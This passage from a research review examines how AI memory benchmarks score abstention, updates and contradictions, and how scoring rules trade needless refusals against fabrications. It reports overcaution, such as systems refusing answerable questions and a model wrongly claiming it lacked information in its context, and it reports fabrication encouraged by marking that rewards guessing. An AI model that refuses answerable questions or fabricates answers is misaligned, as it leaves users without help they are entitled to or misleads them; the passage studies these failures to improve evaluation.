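| 1 million | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.366 | 0.246 | 0.357 | 0.185 |
| 10 million | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.050 |

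At 10 million tokens, the system without retrieval recalled none of the details in the test and had its best abstention score. ReadAgent, an older system that condenses long text into short summaries, showed a similar pattern, with abstention scores from 0.750 to 0.928 and update scores from 0.000 to 0.150. Judged by abstention alone, ReadAgent would rank well ahead of LIGHT at every length.

More text can also increase refusals, however. When Tavakoli and colleagues raised the number of exchanges LIGHT retrieves from 5 to 15, abstention improved at all four lengths, by 0.04 to 0.15. Abstention also rose when they switched off the relevance filter on the notes, which gives the reader more text. One possible explanation is that a few passages chosen for their closeness to the question look like an answer, while a wider selection makes it clearer that the answer is missing. Nobody has tested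 this on BEAM. Outside chat memory, *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less when given retrieved passages, even though their overall performance improved. The content of the text probably matters as much as its length.

### Six memory systems against raw history

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a comparison of explicit memory with raw-history retrieval. They built each of the six memories once, left it unchanged, and tried 64 combinations of search method and text limit with the same answering prompt. Raw-history retrieval performed best overall on both LongMemEval and BEAM-100K. It also led with most of the other reader models they tried, although explicit memory did better on LongMemEval with the smallest one, Qwen3-1.7B.

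The breakdown by question type uses one search model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. For each type, it compares the best of three raw-history set-ups with the best of the six memory systems.

| Question type | Questions | Best raw-history retrieval | Best explicit memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, updates | 72 | 88.9% | 79.2% | −9.7 |
| LongMemEval, abstention | 30 | 70.0% | 76.7% (SimpleMem) | +6.7 |
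| LongMemEval, all | 500 | 73.2% | 69.0% | −4.2 |
| BEAM, updates | 40 | 46.2% | 43.8% | −2.4 |
| BEAM, contradictions | 40 | 53.8% | 56.2% (MemoryBank, A-Mem) | +2.4 |
| BEAM, abstention | 40 | 61.2% | 76.2% (HyperMem) | +15.0 |
| BEAM, all | 400 | 57.7% | 54.4% | −3.3 |

Explicit memory systems are built to update knowledge, but they trailed on updating in both benchmarks. Abstention was the only ability on which they led in both.

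The two systems that led on abstention were poor memories by other measures. With its own search and prompt, SimpleMem had the lowest overall accuracy of the six systems on both benchmarks, at 46.4% and 29.0%. HyperMem lost information when it rewrote conversations into separate facts. On BEAM's update questions, its reader scored only 37.5% even when it received the right items, against 72.5% with the original turns. Such rewriting may still make it easier for a reader to detect missing information, for example that none of the short facts about Dr. Smith is about Dr. Johnson.

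If skill explained their refusal scores, I would expect these two memories to do well on at least some of the other question types too, but they mostly didn't.

Lost information is therefore the likelier explanation, though it is not proven. The 1,000-token limit gave the reader roughly similar amounts of text from every system, so any difference came from the text's content. To settle the matter, Zhou and colleagues would have to report how often each system refused answerable questions.

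The contradiction scores differ sharply from Tavakoli and colleagues' results on the same conversations. In that study, contradiction resolution was the weakest ability, scoring 0.05 or less with retrieval. Here it scored higher than both temporal reasoning and event ordering. The cause is unclear because the reader, the search and the judge all changed between the two studies, but memory systems don't seem to always be weakest at resolving contradictions.

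### Two questions out of thirty

SimpleMem's lead on LongMemEval's abstention questions, 76.7% against 70.0%, is 23 correct answers against 21. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.16$$

so a measured 70% is compatible with anything from about 54% to 86%. To detect a true gap of this size with reasonable confidence, a tester would need roughly 700 unanswerable questions, or fewer if the two systems tend to fail on the same ones. HaluMem, with 828 questions about things the user never mentioned, is large enough. LongMemEval and BEAM-100K are not.

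The comparison also favours explicit memory slightly, because the best of six scores benefits more from luck than the best of three. If all nine set-ups had a true rate of 70% and their errors were independent, the best of the six would still beat the best of the three by about 3.5 points on average, which is half of the observed gap. The real effect is probably smaller, because the systems share a reader and a set of questions, so their errors aren't fully independent.

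BEAM's 15-point gap is more impressive, but it is within the margin of error, which is about 20 points for a difference between two scores on 40 questions. The update result on LongMemEval, 64 correct answers against 57, is also within its margin of about 12 points. That result is somewhat firmer than it looks, because even the best of six explicit-memory results was lower.

### Refusals in group chats

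*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for workplace chats with several people, in four simulated industries with 30,000 messages each. The right answer can depend on who asks. Update questions concern decisions that the group later changed, such as a moved deadline, and abstention questions ask for facts that the chat doesn't contain. GPT-5 wrote the answers for every system, so the differences between systems come mainly from their memories.

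| System | Abstention | Updates | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 82.6% | 4.7% | 25.7% |
| BM25 keyword search | 78.0% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| MemGPT | 78.0% | 17.8% | 28.2% |
| Hindsight | 77.1% | 17.8% | 46.0% |
| Search by meaning (text-embedding-3-large) | 75.2% | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| HippoRAG | 75.2% | 27.1% | 39.7% |
| A-Mem | 67.9% | 22.4% | 35.1% |
| GraphRAG | 67.0% | 14.0% | 20.6% |

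Mem0 had the best abstention score and the worst update score. In the technology chats, it scored 89.3% on abstention and zero on updates. Yang and colleagues attribute its refusals to "conservative storage rather than calibrated refusal". The published percentages fit a total of 715 questions, 109 of them on abstention. On those counts, 90 of Mem0's 184 correct answers were refusals. A program that always refused would have scored 15% overall.

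A weak memory doesn't guarantee refusals, because a search that misses the evidence can still return plenty of related text. GraphRAG, a retrieval system that builds a graph of people and things from the text, had both the lowest overall score and the lowest abstention score. Yang and colleagues found that Mem0 kept obsolete statements alongside the new ones, so empty storage doesn't fully explain its failure on updates.

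The low update scores need some caution because Yang and colleagues accepted only questions that a retrieval-based solver had failed. The benchmark is therefore hard by design, and its scores aren't comparable with LongMemEval's.

### Counting the other refusals

A tester can expose indiscriminate refusing by counting refusals on all questions, including the answerable ones. *REMem* (2026), which describes a memory system of that name, did this on LoCoMo, where 446 of the 1,986 questions are adversarial, meaning unanswerable. Graphiti, a graph-based memory system, refused 954 times, and only 38.9% of those refusals were right. REMem refused 344 times, and 73.3% of its refusals were right. Graphiti would still rank first on an abstention score alone, because it refused 83.6% of the unanswerable questions and REMem refused 56.8%.

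A combined measure called F1, which is high only when both of these percentages are high, gives REMem 64.0% and Graphiti about 53%. The always-refusing program would get about 37%, because it would catch every unanswerable question but only 22.5% of its refusals would be correct. Mem0 refused only 90 times in this test, although it had abstained on almost every unmentioned fact in MemTrace. How readily a system refuses evidently depends on the reader, the instructions and the material, not just on the memory software.

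*MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark that extends memory tests beyond text, found no system that was good at both answering and refusing. MemoryOS correctly refused more than 88% of the unanswerable questions, but it also wrongly refused over 61% of the answerable ones and scored below 26% on them. An agent using the model MiMo-V2.5 scored 73.2% on the answerable questions but correctly refused only 41.0% of the unanswerable ones. The paper acknowledges that the wording of some unanswerable questions may have revealed that they could not be answered.

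Averaging scores on answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't fully solve the problem. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy on answerable questions a weight of 0.7 and acceptable replies to unanswerable ones a weight of 0.3. A program that always refused would still score 30 out of 100 under that formula, while the best score on one of the paper's datasets was 53.6.

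### Asking the same question of two histories

Testers can remove any reward for indiscriminate refusal by asking the same question with two histories that differ only in whether they contain the answer. For example, they could ask "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" once with a history in which the user mentioned monthly visits and once with a history in which the user did not. The system gets credit only if it answers in the first case and abstains in the second.

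Let $a_i$ be 1 if the system answers the answerable version of pair $i$ correctly, and let $u_i$ be 1 if it abstains on the unanswerable version. Both are 0 otherwise. The paired score is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i$$

| Strategy | Answerable versions | Unanswerable versions | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Never abstain, and answer correctly whenever possible | 100% | 0% | 0% |
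| Abstain at random half the time, otherwise answer correctly | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Abstain exactly when the answer is missing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that abstains at random, with probability $r$ regardless of the evidence, has an expected score of at most $r(1-r)$, which peaks at 25% when $r = 0.5$. Pairing also removes the wording clues that were a problem in MOSAIC, because both versions use the same words.

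*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* applies the same idea to requests for deletion. Each of its 50 dialogues has a control version in which small talk replaces the request to forget. The tester asks about the fact in the same words after both versions, and a system gets credit for forgetting only if it remembered the fact in the control. LangMem with the reader Qwen3-32B, for example, recalled just 21.9% of the facts in the control versions. Without the controls, many facts it had never stored could have been counted as successfully forgotten.

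The benchmark also includes questions about facts that nobody wanted deleted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 81 of these when given the full context, and in 66 of those cases it made a blanket statement that it didn't have the information. It had become too cautious, since the text was in its context.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which studies question answering outside chat memory, tests each question with four versions of the retrieved passages. The model should answer when the passages support the answer or are partly degraded, and abstain when the evidence is missing or a passage contains a planted wrong answer. HabitusMem's preference tests follow the same principle.

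Other memory benchmarks are close to this design but don't fully match it. *MemTrace* takes its missing and conflicting cases from a separate set of distractor facts. An assistant with an empty memory would pass Garg and colleagues' question about Noah Brooks, unless the tester also required a correct answer about Yuki Tanaka, whom the stored essay describes.

LongMemEval already has 30 near-pairs that testers could score jointly, since each abstention question is an altered version of an ordinary one. Testers could also make far more pairs by deleting the evidence sessions for ordinary questions and asking the same questions again. Without the open-ended preference questions, this would give about 440 pairs and a margin of error of roughly 4 points instead of 16. Testers would have to check that the filler sessions didn't contain the answer by accident.

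For update questions, the same method gives three histories instead of two. If the history contains both statements about Dr. Smith, the right answer is "every week". If the later one is deleted, the answer is "every two weeks", and if both are deleted, the assistant should abstain. Getting all three right would show that a system follows the evidence, which neither an update score nor an abstention score can show alone. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) similarly argues for comparing update scores with those of a trivial program that returns the last value written. That program would pass the three-way test whenever it could tell which statements were about Dr. Smith, so the test would measure how well a system finds and orders the evidence, not any deeper kind of revision.

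## What it costs to refuse too often

Paired questions stop a system from earning credit by refusing everything, but they treat a needless refusal and a fabrication as equally bad, and users may not. If an assistant says it doesn't know how often a user sees Dr. Smith, the user has to look it up or repeat it, but if it gives the wrong frequency, the user may miss an appointment. How often an assistant should refuse depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones and on how much harm a wrong answer does.

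### Coverage and risk

Engineers studied this trade-off long before language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and showed how the system's error rate relates to its rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model of such systems. Researchers now call the general approach selective prediction.

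Two numbers describe a system that may abstain. If it receives $N$ questions, answers $A$ of them and gets $W$ of those answers wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{W}{A}$$

Suppose the system assigns each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and replies only when that confidence is above a threshold. A high threshold gives low coverage and usually low risk, because the system answers only the questions it is surest about. Lowering the threshold adds less certain answers, so a graph of risk against coverage usually rises from left to right. It ends at full coverage, where risk is the error rate of a system that never abstains.

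The shape of the line shows how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If 20 of 100 questions have no answer in the history, a perfect system's risk stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then rises to 20% at full coverage. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the line is flat. Refusing more often then removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the remaining answers are no more reliable.

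A better memory can reduce both wrong answers and needless refusals, while a new abstention threshold only trades one for the other. An abstention score alone can't show which of these changes occurred. For example, MemTrace's shared answering prompt probably just made systems more cautious, since they abstained more but corrected fewer false premises.

### How sure is sure enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a marking rule that sets the threshold directly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

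$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The term $pt$ cancels from both sides and leaves $p > t$, so the system should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

Suppose an assistant has found two frequencies for Dr. Smith and is 70% sure that "every week" is the current one. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so it should answer. With the same evidence but a penalty of 3, the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

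Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. Some school and university exams already do this, and students adjust how much they guess. A model that isn't told the penalty can't adjust to it, so a low score could mean only that it answered as if the penalty were different.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing. LoCoMo's ordinary questions reward it too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however little confidence the system has in an answer. Of ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than a reply of fair quality that contains fabrications.

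In April 2026, the same researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions unrelated to chat memory.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
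| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. It also refused some questions it could have answered correctly. When told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

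Kalai and colleagues also tested a check on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, the check reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the marking rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models, which may be less overconfident, have since replaced all four.

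The same incentive exists in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its confidence less reliable and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The paper's remedy is to have the model state its confidence with each answer and to add a Brier score to the reward. This score depends on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so overconfidence and underconfidence both reduce the reward.

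A separate abstention category, like the one in LongMemEval, partly corrects this because it gives a point for some refusals. But the system doesn't know which category a question belongs to. Let $q$ be the probability that the history contains no answer, and $p$ the probability that the system's best answer is right. The expected score is $p$ for answering and $q$ for abstaining, so the system scores best by answering whenever $p > q$.

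The remaining probability, $1-p-q$, is the chance that the history contains an answer but the system has the wrong one. LongMemEval's marking does not penalize that error. If a search returns both "every two weeks" and "every week" without dates, the history clearly contains an answer, so $q$ is close to zero. Under this marking, the system should pick one at random. An abstention category therefore discourages answers about Dr. Johnson but gives the system no reason to admit doubt about Dr. Smith.

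Kalai and colleagues argue that even an ideal test of fabrication can have little influence if most other tests reward guessing. LongMemEval has a similar imbalance within it, with 30 abstention questions and 470 ordinary ones.

Adding a penalty $L$ for every wrong answer brings the doubtful cases in. If correct abstentions still earn a point, the system should answer when

$$p > \frac{q + L}{1 + L}$$

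With no penalty, this is the earlier rule, $p > q$. With a penalty of 1 and a 20% chance that there is no answer, the system should answer only if its answer is more than 60% likely to be correct.

### Three systems and 100 questions

An invented example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Three systems are each asked 100 questions, 80 with an answer in the history and 20 without. A correct answer or a correct abstention earns 1 point, and a needless refusal earns 0. System A never abstains, B abstains often, and C is in between.

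| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| Fabrications on unanswerable questions | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 71% |
| Risk | 36% | 4% | 15% |
| **Score, no penalty** | 64 | 68 | **77** |
| **Score, penalty of 1** | 28 | **66** | **66** |
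| **Score, penalty of 3** | −44 | **62** | 44 |

C is best when the penalty for an error is less than 1 point, and B is best when it is more. A would rank first on the answerable questions alone, with 64 right answers to C's 60 and B's 48, and B would rank first on the 20 unanswerable ones alone.

The ranking also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share were only 5% and each system kept the same rates of success and failure, C would outscore B until the penalty for an error reached about 1.7 points. Benchmark designers choose the share, so a developer would need to know how often real users ask about things they never mentioned.

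Some benchmarks give fixed partial credit for abstaining instead of setting a penalty for wrong answers. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test of general knowledge, each question asks for three facts, and an abstention earns one point out of three. A model therefore scores higher by answering if it would get more than one fact right on average. This standard is fairly lenient, equivalent to deducting half a point for a wrong answer to a one-point question with a single answer.

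No single confidence threshold can suit every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Mistakes about a user also vary in harm. Misremembering a favourite film wastes an evening at worst, but misremembering a drug allergy could injure someone. An assistant could reasonably have a low threshold for answering about the film and a very high one for the allergy, whereas benchmarks usually apply one marking rule to every fact.

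### Needless refusals in real systems

*Ground Truth First*, from July 2026, gives a case where a more cautious system didn't make fewer errors, contrary to the assumption in the example. A program first sets the facts of an invented user's life and the dates between which each one holds, and a language model then writes the chats and emails. The longer part of the test follows six users for nine weeks. After three, six and nine weeks, each memory system answered the same 108 questions. The test ran three times, which gives 972 answers per system. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the reader throughout.

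| Memory system | Marked right | Specific wrong answer | Abstained, marked wrong | Specific wrong answers as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 72.9% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 62.7% |
| Summary of limited length | 79.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% | 72.1% |
| Graph of facts and their sources | 81.8% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 83.6% |
| Layered (graph and summary) | 86.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 93.9% |

The 98 refusals that the judge marked wrong, most of them probably needless, did not make the search by meaning safer, because it still gave more specific wrong answers than the layered system. The last column seems to favour it because these refusals were more than a third of its errors, and a user can at least recognise a refusal. The layered system scores higher with any penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3, it gets 468 points and the search by meaning gets 214.

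Still, the layered system might do better by refusing more often, because it very rarely refused when it was wrong. At a penalty of 3, an extra check on its answers would raise its score as long as the check blocked fewer than three right answers for every wrong one. The paper recommends such a check but doesn't test one on these questions.

These counts are rough. A program looked for phrases such as "don't know" in the answers the judge had marked wrong, so a reply that hedged and then gave a wrong value counted as a refusal. Nobody has compared the program's decisions with people's. Most of the differences in specific wrong answers also disappeared under a second, stricter judge, with rates ranging from 22.7% to 23.9% of all answers. The layered system was still the most accurate of the four and the least likely to abstain when wrong.

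An earlier step in the same study shows how caution can lead a model to withhold useful answers. Before testing any memory, the researchers gave a model everything that had been written about a user and asked it 220 questions, to check that the text supported the answers. It failed five. The paper attributes these failures to the model's reluctance to state facts found only in someone else's email, such as one from a relative. That reluctance also protects users against false claims planted in incoming mail, so a developer who trained it away would remove that protection.

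Few other studies measure over-abstention by memory systems directly. REMem's paper and MOSAIC counted refusals on answerable questions, and both found systems that refused far too often. LongMemEval scores a needless refusal the same as a wrong answer, so its published scores don't show which error a system tends to make.

There is even less evidence on how users react. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission that the model didn't know. Those experiments concerned language models in general, not assistants that remember their users. People may react differently when an assistant forgets something they told it, or when they can see that it is wrong about their own life. If users of these assistants also prefer confident answers, training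 a model on their ratings will tend to increase fabrication.

### Keeping a memory out of the prompt

So far, the reader model has decided whether to abstain after seeing the retrieved material. The system can also decide earlier, by judging whether a memory is safe enough to show to the reader model. In *Learning When to Remember* (April 2026), Iscan built such a filter for AI agents that write and repair software and keep records of past fixes.

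The problem behind it resembles the confusion between Dr. Smith and Dr. Johnson. Two faults can produce almost the same error message but need different repairs. In one pair, the first failure came from an open connection that locked the database, and the second came from an outdated database structure. An agent that searched its memory by similarity would find the wrong fix, apply it confidently and make things worse.

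Iscan's filter uses 16 features of the search results, including how far the best match leads the second best, whether the commands and file paths match, and how often similar memories have misled the agent before. It then selects one of seven actions. Four put some memory into the prompt, and the other three are continuing without memory, abstaining explicitly, and asking for feedback.

The rewards it learns from make a wrong memory much more costly than a missed one. A memory that verifiably helps earns 2 points, a harmful one costs 4, and a correct decision to abstain earns half a point. If a memory is either verifiably helpful, with probability $p$, or harmful, then showing it pays when

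$$2p - 4(1-p) > 0.5(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above about 69%. This leaves out Iscan's smaller rewards and costs, but the reasoning is the same as in the rule for answers.

Ordinary retrieval supplied a memory in all 32 cases designed to look like a stored problem without being one, and Iscan counted 75% of these as false positives, while the filter supplied no memory in any of the cases. In a replay of 40 past events, run twice, the filter succeeded 62.5% of the time with no false positives, while ordinary retrieval succeeded 50.0% of the time with 17.5% false positives.

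But on a separate set of 56 cases that tested when to abstain, the filter withheld memory every time. That was right in 57.1% of cases and needless in 42.9%, the same as a program that never uses its memory. Iscan acknowledges that this setting is too conservative and recommends better calibration. The evidence is also preliminary, because the tests were small, used no language model, and took their labels for success and harm from stored data rather than from actual repairs.

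In a chat assistant, a filter like this could also lead the reader to make false claims about what the user has said. Withholding material should prevent many fabrications, since the reader in Zhou and colleagues' test always abstained on unanswerable questions when it had no memories. But if the filter withholds the only record of Dr. Smith, the reader can't recover the answer and may wrongly tell the user that they never mentioned a Dr. Smith. A safer design would tell the reader that the history contains a related record of doubtful relevance, so that it could at least describe the situation accurately.

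### Better replies than "I don't know"

An assistant that isn't sure enough to answer can do more than refuse. The simplest option is to add a related fact it does know, as in "You haven't mentioned a Dr. Johnson, but you see Dr. Smith every week." This helps a user who has mixed up two names, but the added fact can be out of date, as it was in Hindsight's reply.

Another option is to give the answer with its date: "In May you told me that you see Dr. Smith every week." If the record is accurate, this statement stays true even if the frequency has since changed, and the user can judge whether it still applies. This suits facts that may have changed without the user mentioning it. But the user then has to check the answer, and they may have asked because they can't remember. A dated answer also gets no credit under LongMemEval's update rule if the value has changed.

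The assistant can also ask. Suppose the user knows the answer and a question costs them $a$ points' worth of trouble. Asking then yields $1-a$, and it beats answering straight away when

$$(1-p)(1+L) > a$$

If the assistant loses half a point for asking the user a question and 3 points for an error, it should ask whenever it is less than 87.5% sure. With no penalty for errors, it should ask only below 50%. Asking makes most sense when the assistant needs the fact for some other task. For example, a user who wants help planning next month can easily confirm how often they see their therapist, but a user who asks the assistant how often they go probably can't.

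*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, August 2026) tests whether models choose sensibly among such options. Each item in the benchmark contains something a user once said, a possible memory drawn from it, and a later situation in which that memory might matter. The model has to choose one of four actions.

| Action | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persist | The user stated something lasting | "I always prefer dark mode", when setting up a new workspace |
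| Use for now only | It applied to one task or period | A citation style for one report, when writing a different one |
| Verify | The world may have changed, and an outside source can tell | A restaurant was open one evening, and the user wants to go next month |
| Clarify | Only the user can settle it | "Make it like last time", when several earlier items fit |

The main test has 70 items. Two people who had not written the benchmark labelled them independently and agreed on 94.3%, and a third settled the disagreements. The correct action was to verify for 18 items and to clarify for 12. The table shows how many of these each model got right, first with only the definitions of the four actions and then with a short list of rules for choosing among them.

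| Model | Verify, definitions only | Verify, with rules | Clarify, definitions only | Clarify, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Every model was better at recognising when to check an outside source than when to ask the user, even with a third prompt that included worked examples. With so few items, only three of the 12 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those involved Claude. The rules also left out some situations that the labellers had treated as reasons to ask, so the models' low scores may partly reflect incomplete instructions.

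This weakness matters for personal memory because an assistant can rarely check facts about the user against an outside source. It can look up a restaurant's opening hours, but unless it can read the user's calendar, only the user can confirm how often they see Dr. Smith.

A model can also check too often. With definitions only, Haiku chose to verify 36 times, and only 17 of those choices were right. With a short set of rules, it chose to verify 21 times, and 17 were still right. The rules removed most of its needless checks without making it miss more of the necessary ones, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.9% to 85.7%.

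Naming the right action is also easier than taking it. When Li and colleagues gave the models four tools, including ones for writing to memory and asking the user, the models' choices matched their earlier ones on only 23% to 57% of items. Gemma wrote to memory 41 times, checked a source once and never asked a question. The tool prompt also differed from the first prompt in other ways, so the tools themselves may not have caused the mismatch. But developers can't assume that a model will ask a question when it recognises the need for one.

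The benchmark doesn't include users' answers or measure how much the questions annoy them. Li and colleagues assume that permanently saving a wrong memory is worse than asking an unnecessary question. They also note that a program that knew each item's scenario type and the usual action for that type would get 80% right, so the items are more predictable than real conversations. In a smaller set of 36 items based on real chats, only two called for asking the user a question. If that proportion held more widely, an assistant could ask whenever it needed to without interrupting people often, but 36 items are too few to show that it does.
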